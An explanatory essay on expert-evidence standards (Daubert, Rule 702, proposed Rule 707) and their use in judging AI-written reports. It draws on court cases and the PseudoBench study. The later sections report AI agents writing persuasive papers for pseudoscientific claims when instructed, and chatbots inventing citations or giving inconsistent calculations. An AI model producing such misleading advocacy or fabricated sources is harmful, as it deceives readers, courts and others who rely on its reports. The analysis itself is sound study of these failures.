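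- Scientists broadly agree that benzene causes AML as a class.
- The subtypes of AML, including APL, probably all begin with damage to the same kind of stem cell.
- Substances that the body makes from benzene damage chromosomes in the bone marrow.
- Some of these substances also block an enzyme that keeps chromosomes in order, and certain cancer drugs that block the same enzyme are known to cause APL.
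- The few studies that counted APL separately found more of it than expected among exposed workers, though the excess was not statistically significant.

The trial judge found a weakness in each line of evidence and excluded Smith's testimony. For example, drugs that block the enzyme fall into several classes, and not all of them lead to the same leukemia. The First Circuit reversed because the judge had treated the evidence "atomistically", as if Smith had claimed that each line proved the conclusion by itself. Each line supported only a smaller conclusion, which counted in combination with the rest. Any analytical gap came from the judge's evaluating the lines separately.

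The appeals court also thought the trial judge had given too much weight to the lack of statistical significance. About 3.5 people in 100,000 develop AML each year, and 5% to 10% of those cases are APL, so one would expect a single case of APL among 100,000 people every three to six years. Smith estimated that a conclusive study would need hundreds of thousands of heavily exposed workers. The lack of such a study is weak evidence either way when nobody could realistically have run one.

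Critics reply that weighing the evidence is not a method. The National Law Review's *Rejecting Milward* (2012) argues this in its subtitle, and Schachtman Law's *WOE-fully Inadequate Methodology* calls the approach "an ipse dixit by another name". Carl Cranor, a philosopher who testified for Milward, described the method in six steps: find an association, list the plausible explanations, rank them, look for evidence that separates them, consider everything relevant, and integrate it using professional judgment. The criticism has some basis, because an unsupported opinion could get in at the last step. Teitelbaum described little more than that step when he explained his reasoning in Joiner's case. He said that no study answered the question, so he had to "put them all together in my mind".

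Smith also said what each line of evidence was supposed to contribute, so his opponents could attack the links one at a time, and they did. Daniel Kantor, the multiple sclerosis expert in *Davis*, used the same method without showing how he sorted or ranked the evidence. So the method is acceptable when its user shows the work. Following that work is hard for readers too, because long chains of reasoning are easy to misstate. In summarizing Smith's argument, the First Circuit originally wrote that benzene causes the chromosomal damage "characteristic of APL". In its *Errata Sheet*, the court weakened this to the "general types of cellular damage" known to cause APL and added that the excess among exposed workers was not statistically significant.

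The Milwards eventually lost. They had won the right to present expert testimony that benzene can cause APL, but they also had to show that it had caused Brian Milward's. The trial judge excluded their expert on that question, and the First Circuit upheld the exclusion in 2016.

Both sides of this argument can claim support from the 2000 amendment to Rule 702. It added the requirements about sufficient data and reliable methods, and in their committee note the drafters listed five questions that courts had found useful alongside Blackmun's:

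- Did the opinion grow out of research the expert was doing anyway, or did the expert develop it for the lawsuit?
- Has the expert unjustifiably extrapolated from an accepted premise to an unfounded conclusion?
- Has the expert adequately accounted for obvious alternative explanations?
- Is the expert being as careful as in ordinary professional work?
- Does the expert's field reach reliable results on this kind of question?

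The first question comes from Kozinski's Bendectin ruling, and the last two draw on *Kumho Tire*. These three concern the expert or the field, so they are of limited use for a report with no human author. A grader could apply the question about extrapolation, which cites *Joiner*, and the question about alternatives to any report. The report on the hospital's four-day week fails both, because it never justifies extrapolating from software firms to hospitals or mentions that winter might explain the busier ward.

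The question about alternatives covers only obvious ones. An expert who has considered the most obvious other causes and reasonably ruled them out may testify even if some remain, and the jury can decide how much those matter. Joiner's experts handled alternatives better than extrapolation. They acknowledged his smoking and gave it a role in their theory, and Frank explained why smoking alone was unlikely to have caused his cancer at 37.

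### What three thermostat licenses contained

The expert in *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025) misread three contracts and barely extrapolated from them at all. The Federal Circuit decided the case *en banc*, with ten judges instead of the usual three. EcoFactor owned a patent on operating smart thermostats and persuaded a Texas jury that Google's Nest thermostats infringed it. To set the damages, the jury had to estimate what Google would have agreed to pay for a license just before the infringement began.

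EcoFactor's damages expert, David Kennedy, based his estimate on licenses that Daikin, Schneider Electric and Johnson Controls had each paid a lump sum for to settle earlier lawsuits. He testified that the sums reflected a rate per thermostat, which the published opinion gives only as "$X", and that Google should pay this rate because other companies had. The jury awarded EcoFactor just over $20 million.

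The figure does appear in all three licenses, in an introductory "whereas" clause. But each clause records only that EcoFactor had accepted the payment on the basis of what EcoFactor *believed* was a reasonable royalty. The rest of the wording made things worse for Kennedy:

| License | Did the licensee accept $X as reasonable? | How the payment clause described the lump sum |
|---|---|---|
| Daikin | The license recorded only EcoFactor's belief | "Not based upon sales" and not a royalty |
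| Schneider | The license expressly denied any such agreement | "Not based upon sales" and not a royalty |
| Johnson | The license recorded only EcoFactor's belief | No such disclaimer |

Someone checking Kennedy's testimony by searching the three licenses for "$X" would have found it in each one, but would have had to read the whole sentence to see whose opinion the figure was.

Kennedy's only other support was the testimony of EcoFactor's chief executive, Shayan Habib. Habib said the company had calculated each lump sum by multiplying $X by the licensee's past and expected sales. But no one at EcoFactor had seen the sales figures, and neither had Kennedy. Without them the claim is impossible to check, because a payment of $1 million could reflect $1 each on a million thermostats or 10 cents each on ten million.

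Eight of the ten judges held that the trial judge should have excluded Kennedy's opinion because it lacked the "sufficient facts or data" that Rule 702 requires. The trial judge had admitted it without giving reasons. The majority ordered a new trial on damages because $X was central to Kennedy's calculation and might have influenced the jury.

Kennedy could have used the same licenses to support a narrower claim. The majority accepted that they were good evidence of what EcoFactor would have taken for its patents. But they were not evidence of what three other companies had agreed to pay, which would have been stronger evidence of the patents' value.

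The majority also refused to uphold the opinion on evidence Kennedy had not used. In an email during the negotiations, Johnson had written that it was "applying the rates" to a certain period, which suggests that Johnson, at least, may have accepted $X. But the rule requires testimony to be based on sufficient facts, so the majority looked only at what Kennedy had relied on. A grader could likewise give an AI report no credit for supporting facts it left out.

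Judges Reyna and Stark dissented. Reyna complained that the majority had turned a question about evidence into one about what contracts mean, which neither side had argued. The jury had also heard about $X from Habib, without objection from Google, and it seemed to have settled on a much lower rate, so Kennedy's testimony had probably done little harm.

Stark agreed that judges should exclude testimony that unquestionably contradicts its own evidence, but he thought this evidence was open to argument. Schneider might have agreed to use $X in the calculation while denying that it was reasonable. Habib had said that he consulted advisers, and a jury could infer that they had seen the sales figures. In Stark's view, disputed facts can still be sufficient facts. The 2000 committee note says that a judge should not exclude an expert merely because the judge believes the other side's version of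 events. Stark feared that trial judges would now take the ruling as permission to settle factual disputes that belong to the jury.

The majority is more persuasive on Daikin and Schneider, because their licenses say the payment is not based on sales, which is hard to reconcile with testimony that it was calculated from sales. Johnson is less clear, because its license had no such clause. But Kennedy had told the jury that all three companies paid $X, and that is false if even one of them did not.

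### Going beyond a source and contradicting it

Joiner's experts and Kennedy both relied on real documents but made different mistakes. Even if they were all correct, the studies Joiner's experts cited left open whether PCBs had promoted his cancer, and better research could have settled the question in his favor. If the Daikin and Schneider licenses meant what their payment clauses stated, Kennedy's account of them was false, and further research into smart thermostats would not have helped him.

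The courts also treated the two faults differently. In *Joiner*, the trial judge was allowed to exclude the opinion, but another judge might have been allowed to admit it. In *EcoFactor*, the trial judge had to exclude it. This makes sense, because people can reasonably disagree about how far an expert may extrapolate from infant mice, but they have less room to disagree about a flat contradiction. A contradiction also takes less expertise to find. In *EcoFactor*, finding it took a careful reading of the licenses but no knowledge of thermostats. Even so, two of ten experienced judges read the licenses differently from the rest, so graders may sometimes disagree about contradictions too.

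Teitelbaum committed both faults. He had relied on the mouse studies, and when asked how often the oil in the city's transformers was contaminated, he didn't know. For his opinion, he assumed that virtually all of it was, at 50 parts per million or more. The city's tests had found that level in about one transformer in five. Evans mentioned this only in a footnote, though it was probably the easiest problem with Joiner's evidence to check.

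## The acetaminophen and autism litigation: two courts disagree over the same experts

*Joiner* offers little evidence of whether two judges would assess the same testimony alike, because an appeals court can uphold a ruling that its own judges would not have made. The acetaminophen litigation offers better evidence. In December 2023 a trial judge in New York excluded all five of the plaintiffs' experts. In July 2026 an appeals court reviewed the same testimony, often study by study, and reinstated three of the experts.

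About 60% of pregnant women in the United States take acetaminophen (also called paracetamol), the active ingredient in Tylenol. Other common painkillers carry risks of miscarriage or birth defects, and an untreated fever can also harm a pregnancy. Starting in 2022, hundreds of families sued the maker of Tylenol and several retailers, saying the labels should have warned that taking the drug during pregnancy could cause autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in the child. As in *Milward*, the families first needed expert testimony that the drug can cause these conditions at all (general causation).

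### The evidence and the Bradford Hill considerations

The families' main expert was Andrea Baccarelli, an epidemiologist who became dean of Harvard's school of public health. He concluded that taking acetaminophen during pregnancy can cause autism, ADHD and related symptoms in the child. He had to rely mostly on observational studies, which compare exposed and unexposed children, because an experiment on pregnant women would be unethical.

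Most of these studies found risk ratios between 1 and 2. Liew and colleagues, for example, followed 64,322 Danish children. Exposed children were about 1.5 times as likely to have autism together with hyperkinetic disorder, a diagnosis close to severe ADHD, but were not clearly more likely to have autism without hyperkinetic disorder. Baker and colleagues, a team that included Baccarelli, tested newborns' first stools for the drug and found a higher ratio for ADHD, about 2.4.

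An association like this can have other explanations. A woman may take acetaminophen for a fever, and the fever may affect the child. Or the genes that raise a child's risk of ADHD may also make the mother more likely to take painkillers. The second possibility, called genetic confounding, is hard to dismiss because genetic differences account for an estimated 80% of the variation in autism and 74% in ADHD.

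In 1965 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill set out nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. Baccarelli went through all of them:

| Consideration | Question | Baccarelli's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the disease among exposed people? | Met, to a moderate degree |
| Consistency | Do studies of different populations agree? | Strongly met |
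| Dose-response | Does more exposure bring more disease? | Met |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Met |
| Plausibility | Is there a credible biological mechanism? | Met |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit what else is known about the disease? | Met, but given minor weight |
| Analogy | Do similar drugs cause similar harm? | Met, but given very little weight |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the disease? | Met through animal studies, but given minimal weight |
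| Specificity | Is the exposure linked to only one type of disease? | Not met, but "all but irrelevant" today |

A cause has to come before its effect, but none of the other eight considerations is essential. No formula combines the nine into a conclusion, so an expert has to weigh them.

### Why Judge Cote excluded six experts

Judge Denise Cote explained the first exclusions in the Southern District of New York's *In re Acetaminophen* (2023). She accepted that all five experts were eminently qualified and that Hill's approach was generally reliable, but she objected to how they had applied it. An amendment to Rule 702 earlier that month had placed more emphasis on judges' duty to check how experts apply their methods.

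Baccarelli had analyzed autism, ADHD and the symptoms of both together. Cote thought this hid how little evidence there was on autism. Baccarelli had found six original studies of autism, but only two compared use during pregnancy with actual diagnoses. One was the Danish study, and the other found no association. He also relied on a study by Ji and colleagues that measured the drug in umbilical cord blood. It found a link with autism in children who did not have ADHD, but no significant link in children who had both, which is roughly the reverse of the Danish result. In a pooled analysis, both studies support a link between the drug and developmental disorders, but on autism alone they seem to contradict each other.

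Cote also found that Baccarelli's standards changed with the results. Laue and colleagues, another team that included him, found no significant link between the drug and children's intelligence scores. He discounted that study partly because intelligence doesn't bear directly on autism or ADHD. But when Liew and colleagues found lower IQs among exposed children, he didn't mention that limitation. He also cited two meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, as evidence that the research was consistent. He left out the most recent meta-analysis, by Ricci and colleagues, although he praised it elsewhere in his report. That meta-analysis found the autism studies too few or too varied to combine.

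Cote found Baccarelli's treatment of genetic confounding enough by itself to exclude him. One way to test for such confounding is to compare siblings, who share a mother and many of their genes. If the drug causes ADHD, a child exposed to it should be at higher risk than an unexposed brother or sister. Gustavson and colleagues made this comparison in Norway. Among all the children, 29 or more days of use in pregnancy was associated with a doubled risk of ADHD (a ratio of 2.02), but among siblings the ratio fell to 1.06. Eight years earlier, Brandlistuen and colleagues had compared siblings from the same group of families and found that exposed three-year-olds had more behavioral problems. Baccarelli praised the earlier study and dismissed the later one, and Cote said he never explained why.

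Ystrom and colleagues also looked at fathers, because a drug the father takes before conception can't reach the fetus. Fathers' long-term use before conception was about as strongly associated with ADHD (2.06) as mothers' long-term use during pregnancy (2.20), which suggests the cause may be something about these families rather than the drug. Baccarelli replied that fathers' use might reflect mothers' use, since couples often share medicines. Cote did not consider that reply scientifically sound.

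Some newer plaintiffs then hired Roberta Ness, a former president of the American College of Epidemiology, to testify about ADHD alone. Pooling was no longer a problem, but Cote (2024), in *In re Acetaminophen*, excluded Ness too. Ness had argued that the risk was greatest in the third trimester, citing a study by Liew and colleagues that measured ADHD in two ways:

| Risk ratio for use in | First trimester | Second trimester | Third trimester |
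|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of hyperkinetic disorder | 1.35 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| Use of ADHD medication | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.28 |

Ness used the third-trimester figure for medication and ignored the diagnoses, which show the opposite pattern. The differences in both rows are too small to be good evidence of a trend. Ness also quoted a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review, which said that studies suggested "a consistent association" with ADHD, but she left out the next sentence, which said that the findings for particular trimesters were not consistent.

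On genetics, Ness had dismissed the Norwegian sibling study as too small, but had written that a replication would be a cause for greater concern. On the day lawyers questioned her under oath, Ahlqvist and colleagues published a much larger sibling study from Sweden. It found a slightly raised risk of ADHD among exposed children (a ratio of 1.07), which disappeared when siblings were compared (0.98). The Norwegian sibling estimate was compatible with anything from 0.51 to 2.05, so it could not rule out a doubled risk, while the Swedish range was only 0.94 to 1.02. The plaintiffs objected that just 7.5% of the Swedish mothers had reported taking the drug, which seems low. Ahlqvist and colleagues had answered that even large errors in recording its use could not explain the result. Cote added that the plaintiffs had not asked to submit any expert analysis of the study, and that she would have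 excluded Ness's testimony even without the study.

### What the Second Circuit restored

In 2025, while the appeals were pending, the Trump administration linked Tylenol to autism and urged pregnant women to avoid it, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court revives hundreds of private lawsuits linking Tylenol to autism* (2026). In the Second Circuit's *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026), the judges said that the issue before them was not political. They also said they were not deciding whether acetaminophen causes either condition. They were deciding only which experts a jury could hear:

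| Expert | Opinion | Outcome on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Baccarelli, epidemiologist | The drug can cause autism and ADHD | Restored for his Bradford Hill analysis |
| Eric Hollander, psychiatrist | Researchers can reasonably study the two disorders together | Restored for this opinion only |
| Brandon Pearson, toxicologist | Animal and laboratory studies suggest that the drug disrupts brain development | Restored |
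| Robert Cabrera, geneticist | The drug can cause autism and ADHD | Exclusion upheld |
| Stan Louie, professor of pharmacy | At least 28 days of use doubles the risk | Exclusion upheld |
| Ness, epidemiologist | The drug causes ADHD | Not decided |

Hollander had also written his own causal analysis, but the plaintiffs did not appeal its exclusion. The court also set aside the judgment in Ness's group of cases, because those plaintiffs might now prefer to use the restored experts.

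In the full opinion, FindLaw's *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co*, the appeals court argues that Cote held Baccarelli to stricter standards than epidemiologists use. She had criticized his view of dose-response because no study recorded the doses women took, but the appeals judges answered that researchers use the number of days of use as the best available substitute. She had rejected his view of plausibility because nobody knows how autism and ADHD develop. But Hill's question is whether a mechanism is credible, and scientists who already knew the mechanism would have little need for the other considerations. Baccarelli had also named accepted causes of disease with weaker associations, such as secondhand smoke and lung cancer. The appeals court is persuasive on these points because Cote cited no scientific authority for her stricter standard on dose, and her objection to plausibility would rule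 out most research on poorly understood diseases.

The court also accepted the pooling of autism and ADHD studies. Other researchers had combined several mental illnesses in analyses of air pollution, and various oral cancers in analyses of e-cigarettes. The judges added that some diseases might be too different to combine. They noted that Cote had separated the autism studies from the ADHD studies herself, so pooling had not prevented scrutiny. Her example is less reassuring about whether jurors could do the same, since her opinion is 148 pages long.

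On selective use of evidence, the judges wrote that experts may prefer one study to another if they give "a coherent, scientifically plausible reason". They found that Baccarelli had given such a reason for how he weighed the sibling studies. He had said that comparing siblings tends to hide real effects, because it also removes genetic factors through which the drug may act. If he is right, an association that persists among siblings is stronger evidence of an effect, and the disappearance of an association is weaker evidence against one. For the study of fathers, the judges pointed to the paper's own suggestion that the drug might affect sperm, which would make fathers a poor comparison group.

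These answers don't cover all of Cote's objections. In a second analysis, Baccarelli marked down the later sibling study partly for its small size, although it had 380 families in which siblings differed in long-term exposure and the earlier study, which he rated more highly, had 134 pairs. The appeals judges did not consider that analysis. They also did not discuss the two intelligence studies, which seem to be the clearest example of a standard that changed with the result. They said their list of Cote's errors was not exhaustive, so their silence doesn't mean they agreed with her about these studies.

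Pearson is the hardest of the restored experts to assess. Some animal studies found more of a certain behavior after exposure, and others found less. Pearson argued that a change in either direction could show that the drug had disrupted brain development. Cote saw no support for this beyond Pearson's own authority. The appeals judges admitted that the argument sounded counterintuitive, but Pearson had cited published guidance that variable results can themselves be a sign of harm. He had also gone through the contrary laboratory studies, including one that tested rat brain cells on their third day, although such cells need at least seven days to mature. But a theory that counts both an increase and a decrease in its favor is harder to prove wrong, which is a weakness under *Daubert*'s question about testing.

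The judges described their approach as a "middle-ground" between two principles. A trial judge has to take a hard look at how an expert applied a method, but can't exclude the expert merely for being unpersuasive. If the expert cites a published paper that agrees, the judge still has to check whether the paper reflects how scientists in the field work or is a one-off opinion that they would reject. The court conceded that all this is hard to do in practice.

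### The two experts both courts rejected

Cabrera found that every Bradford Hill consideration except specificity was met, but he did not say how much weight he gave each one. Kantor's analysis in *Davis* had much the same fault. The Second Circuit thought that jurors who rejected one of Cabrera's findings would therefore be unable to tell whether his conclusion still held.

Louie's errors were easier to see. He said three studies had found that more than 28 days of use doubled the risk of an autism or ADHD diagnosis. None had examined autism diagnoses, and one had not examined diagnoses at all. He also misread an average. The studies had grouped all mothers who took the drug for about 28 days or more, up to the whole pregnancy. Suppose half of them stopped soon after day 28 and their children had the same risk as unexposed children, while the other half continued for months and their children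 had triple that risk. The group as a whole would show a doubled risk, even though 28 days of use had done no harm. The judges quoted *Joiner*'s phrase "too great an analytical gap."

The two courts agreed about a missing explanation and a misreported source. They disagreed mostly about whether the reasons an expert had given were good enough. Graders will probably find it easier to agree on whether a report explains why it preferred a study than on whether that explanation is sound.

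### The arguments over the ruling

In Drug & Device Law's *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal* (2026), the defense lawyer Eric Alexander calls the decision "really misguided". He argues that the court lost sight of the plaintiffs' burden of showing that their experts' testimony was reliable, and that the judges asked whether the experts' methods were generally accepted when they should have asked whether the experts had applied them reliably and had enough evidence. The second complaint is partly right. The judges repeatedly defended Baccarelli by pointing out that other scientists had read the same studies in a similar way, which doesn't show that he applied his own standards consistently. But they did examine how the experts applied their methods, and upheld two exclusions for that reason.

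The plaintiffs' lawyer Ruth Rizkalla, quoted in Carlson Law Firm's *Second Circuit Reopens the Door for Tylenol Plaintiffs Seeking Answers*, says the ruling recognizes that the experts have "a sound basis to testify" and lets mothers and children pursue their claims. The opinion's stronger argument is that Rule 702 requires testimony to be reliable but not necessarily correct, and qualified scientists do disagree about this evidence. Even Stephen Faraone, who testified for the companies that the evidence does not show causation, had coordinated a 2021 review that recognized a correlation between the drug and ADHD. Excluding the experts had ended about 550 cases before a jury could hear them. Had they been allowed to testify, the companies could still have cross-examined them and called their own experts.

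That argument is weaker for AI reports, which usually face no cross-examination. A grader may therefore have good reason to be as strict as Cote about uneven standards, even if a court should leave the matter to a jury.

The Second Circuit refused the companies' request to reconsider, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*. The ruling sends the cases back to the trial court. The appeals judges suggested that the trial court might invite both sides to address the many studies published since Cote's decision.

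### How consistently judges apply the tests

If we treat the two courts as graders of the original five experts, they agreed on two, or 40%. Cote excluded everyone, so chance agreement is also 40%, and kappa is zero. Five experts are too few for that number to mean much, and the appeals court was not an independent grader, because it had read Cote's reasons and was reviewing whether her rulings fell within her discretion. Its disagreement over three experts is therefore stronger than an ordinary difference of opinion. The appeals judges might have admitted the other two if the decision had been theirs, so the agreement on those two is weaker than it would be between independent graders.

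Judges find the line between gatekeeper and decision-maker hard to draw. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Judge Adalberto Jordan of the Eleventh Circuit called it "unintelligible" while hearing a case about the heartburn drug Zantac in 2025. At the acetaminophen hearing a month later, Judge Gerard Lynch of the Second Circuit said that judges are "not supposed to play scientist" but must closely examine what scientists say.

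Survey evidence suggests that many judges have struggled with the concepts too. Gatowski and colleagues questioned 400 state court judges about the Daubert factors for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). The judges overwhelmingly supported gatekeeping, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (whether evidence could prove a theory wrong) and 4% of error rates.

The survey is now 25 years old, and it measured how well judges understand the concepts rather than how consistently they rule. Judges who misunderstand error rates in the same way could still agree. Cote and the appeals judges disagreed even though they all handled risk ratios and confidence intervals competently. To measure consistency directly, researchers would have to give many judges the same expert reports and have each rule without seeing the others' decisions.

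## Expert reports written by AI, and the proposed Rule 707

Lawyers could ask Baccarelli why he preferred one sibling study to another, because he had weighed them himself. In several recent cases, an AI system had done much of the work, and the expert who presented that work to the court knew little about how the system had reached its conclusions.

### Experts who could not explain their own evidence

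In *Celsius Network* (2023), a bankruptcy case, an expert submitted a 172-page report that an AI system had generated within 72 hours. He testified that people would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write something as comprehensive. He took longer to read the report than the system took to generate it. According to the ruling, which Drug & Device Law quotes at length, he had not looked at the underlying material for any source that the report cited, and he didn't know what his team had done to review or summarize that material.

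The court excluded the report under Rule 702, citing mistakes, duplicated paragraphs, and the lack of any standards controlling how the AI system operated. The existence of such standards is one of the Daubert factors. An attentive reader could have spotted the duplicated paragraphs, but could not have told from the report that the expert had not read the sources.

The problem was that the expert vouched for a report without knowing whether its sources supported it. The speed was not a problem in itself, since research agents now write reports in minutes. A manager who forwards an AI report to colleagues without opening its sources is in much the same position as the expert.

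In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court that handles estates and trusts considered a damages calculation that a witness had made with help from Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. The witness could not remember what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had relied on, or explain how it arrived at an answer. Nobody testified about whether the calculation allowed for fund fees or tax. The judge then tried the calculation on Copilot and got three different answers, none of which matched the witness's figure.

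The court called the opinion "inherently unreliable" and rejected it. It also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that such evidence should go through a hearing under the general acceptance test, which New York still uses.

If one calculation produces three different answers, at least two are wrong, though how much that matters depends on how far apart they are. Three identical answers could also have been wrong, because Copilot could have left out tax every time. An ordinary spreadsheet would have shown the starting sum, the rate of return and any deductions, so the other side could check them.

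The court also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court. Copilot replied that experts should verify them first, and the court took this as a sign that its developers saw a need for human supervision. They probably did, but the reply is poor evidence of it, just as an assurance that the calculations were perfectly reliable would have been poor evidence that they were.

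### Invented citations

The fault in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) was much easier to find. Minnesota was defending its law restricting political deepfakes and had hired a professor to explain their dangers. He used AI to prepare his declaration, which cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He admitted the errors, and the state asked to file a corrected version. The judge refused and excluded his testimony.

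The judge was particularly troubled that the professor normally used reference software to check citations in his academic articles but had not done so here. Under *Kumho Tire*, experts should be as careful in court as in their ordinary work.

The judge did not have to decide whether the professor's conclusions followed from his real sources, and they may well have. Excluding the whole document makes sense for a sworn declaration, because the court must be able to trust the person who signed it. A grader who rejected a whole AI report over invented sources would learn nothing about its reasoning, so a rubric should probably score invented sources separately.

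In *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025), the fault was less serious and the court responded less severely. Someone had found a real article through Google and linked to it correctly, but Claude produced a false title and false authors when used to format the citation. The court struck the paragraph containing the citation and counted the error against the expert's credibility.

The blog *Drug & Device Law* agrees with the result in *Kohls* but not with the judge's reasoning. Courts don't let one expert simply repeat another's opinion, and the blog argues that an expert who repeats an AI system's output is doing the same thing. It would exclude AI-generated expert reports unless someone can validate how the algorithm works, which it considers impossible for most large language models.

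The comparison fits *Celsius* and *Weber*, but the proposed remedy goes too far. An expert who checks every source and can defend every step has adopted the reasoning, even if AI wrote the first draft. Courts already distinguish between ways of using AI. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an expert wrote a report based on decades of practical experience, then asked ChatGPT about the best way to secure a hammer head to its handle. ChatGPT's answer matched his opinion. The court admitted the opinion because he had not relied on ChatGPT to form it.

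### A report written to show "0% at fault"

In 2020 an explosion at Watson Grinding, a manufacturing plant in Houston, killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. Federal investigators traced it to a degraded, badly crimped welding hose that had leaked flammable gas. Homeowners sued Watson Grinding and 3M, alleging that 3M had failed to service the plant's gas detection system properly.

3M's expert witness used ChatGPT to write significant portions of his report. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) quotes his prompts. He asked for help creating "an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M" that would also "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion".

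The prompts came to light because the other side could obtain them in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant material. They then became public in a $61 million case while other litigation over the explosion was ongoing.

The expert had chosen the conclusion before ChatGPT wrote anything. A report could correctly cite the federal agency's finding about the hose to argue that the hose caused the explosion and 3M was therefore blameless. That wouldn't follow, because the homeowners' complaint was about the detectors, and a working detector may warn people of a leak in time even though it can't prevent one. A model told to arrive at 0% will tend to write a lot about the hose and little about the maintenance of the detectors, though every sentence it writes could be true.

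The instruction also removes most of the value of the expert's overall judgment. An expert's finding of no fault is evidence for a company only if the expert would have been less likely to reach it if the company were at fault. If the expert would have written "0%" either way, the finding isn't evidence. The report's arguments may still be good, since wanting a conclusion to be true doesn't make it false. But the reader has to check each argument and work out what the author left out.

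That is hard to do from the finished report, which doesn't include the prompt. Readers also can't tell that evidence was omitted unless they already know about it or an opponent supplies it. Hired experts have always been under pressure to help the side that pays them. A lawyer could give a human expert the same instruction in an unrecorded conversation, but using ChatGPT left a written record of it.

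### Research agents told to defend pseudoscience

*PseudoBench* (2026) tests what research agents do when a user supplies a false conclusion and asks for a paper supporting it. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two universities collected 8,484 items from Wikipedia and a Chinese forum for fringe science. They turned the usable ones into claims with supporting "evidence" and chose 200 of the most absurd, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine. They excluded anything scientists might seriously debate, so an agent could not reasonably treat these claims as open questions.

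Seven agents then did the whole job, from planning the research and writing code to producing a formatted paper. Each agent had instructions not to write a neutral overview, to choose material and methods favorable to the claim, and not to turn the task into "an external truth-checking exercise". The agents ran on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken.

The agents nearly always complied. They refused outright 0% to 4% of the time. In another 1.5% to 13.4% of the papers, depending on the agent, they rejected the claim or replaced it with a weaker one. Papers took an average of 3.5 to 14 minutes to produce.

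An AI judge scored every paper on 14 criteria in three groups: the paper's quality, its alignment with the pseudoscientific claim and its power to mislead. The researchers averaged the three group scores into a "hazard" score out of 100 and subtracted that from 100 to get "resistance". The best agent's resistance was 27.4.

Quality counts toward hazard, so a well-written refutation gets a lower resistance score. A paper that scored 90 for quality and zero on both other groups would have a hazard score of 30 and a resistance score of only 70. The score therefore doesn't mean that the agent resisted about a quarter of the claims.

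The researchers also gave all 200 tasks to one of the agents, OpenAI's Codex, with the slanted instructions removed:

| Codex's papers | Slanted prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| Alignment with the claim | 77.6 | 42.5 |
| Power to mislead | 74.2 | 19.7 |
| Share that rejected or replaced the claim | 7.0% | 48.5% |

The same agent rejected the same claims about seven times as often when nobody told it which side to take. The quality of the papers barely changed, so it would not help a reader guess which prompt had produced them.

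The researchers stress that Codex still supported pseudoscience in the remaining 51.5% of cases. That figure is probably too high, because they counted a paper as rejecting the claim only if it got the lowest of five scores for preserving it. A paper that weakened the claim considerably, and so got the second-lowest score, would count as support.

Checking the citations would not have identified the worst papers. Codex had the lowest rate of apparently invented external citations (3.9%), and an agent called EvoScientist had the highest (18.0%). But under the slanted prompt, Codex's papers scored higher for hazard than EvoScientist's (80.6 against 73.1).

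The agents were also more likely to preserve claims about physics, engineering and earth science than claims about mathematics or mysticism. The researchers suggest that agents can imitate familiar formulas and experiments for physical claims, while a calculation can directly show that a mathematical claim is false. An agent would have less reason to object to a claim that a company bears no blame for an explosion, because that is far less absurd than perpetual motion.

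### What disclosure of the prompts would reveal

The *Kohls* judge said lawyers must ask their witnesses whether they used AI and what they did to verify its output. *Weber* requires lawyers to disclose AI-generated evidence. Neither duty would necessarily have exposed the problem with the 3M report, because a statement that "ChatGPT helped with the drafting" would have been accurate and sounded harmless. The other side needed the prompts to see that the expert had chosen the conclusion first.

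Lawyers may resist handing over an expert's conversations with a chatbot. Federal civil procedure generally protects an expert's drafts from disclosure, and a lawyer could argue that these conversations are part of the drafting. The argument is weak for a prompt like the 3M expert's, which shows how he arrived at his opinion. An instruction to shorten a paragraph is much more like a draft.

Disclosing a single prompt can also mislead. Suppose a model's answer to a neutral question favors the expert's client 20% of the time. If the expert asks five times, the chance of getting at least one favorable answer is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The expert could submit that answer with its neutral prompt, and nobody would know about the other four attempts. The Copilot answers in *Weber* show that repeating a question can produce different answers, so disclosure has to cover every attempt.

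Someone grading an ordinary AI report also needs the user's prompt. If the user asked for the best case for a four-day week, a one-sided report does what they asked. The user is at fault if they later show it to the hospital's managers as a neutral assessment.

### The gap that Rule 707 would close

The experts in all these cases at least had to answer a judge's questions about their methods. But Rule 702 applies to expert testimony, and a party could offer an AI system's output without an expert. A police officer might run a facial recognition program and report the match to the jury without knowing how the program works. A party might also submit the output directly, with a certificate showing that it came from the program but not whether it was right.

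The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 for "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The version published for comment in August 2025 let a judge admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. It applied where Rule 702 would have governed the same evidence from a witness, and it exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

By the deadline in February 2026 the committee had received 59 written comments. Only three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it on the ground that AI output often functions like expert testimony and should have to meet the same standard. The critics made several objections:

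- **It covered too much.** "Machine-generated" could include faxes and emails. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.
- **It could backfire.** The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that it would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. Other critics feared that it would give them a way around hiring an expert. Roth answered that the law already lets them offer AI evidence without one.
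- **It was premature.** A witness whose testimony appears in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026) had searched for cases in which someone offered the conclusions of generative AI without an expert, and found none.
- **It was redundant.** The American Bar Association took this view, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).
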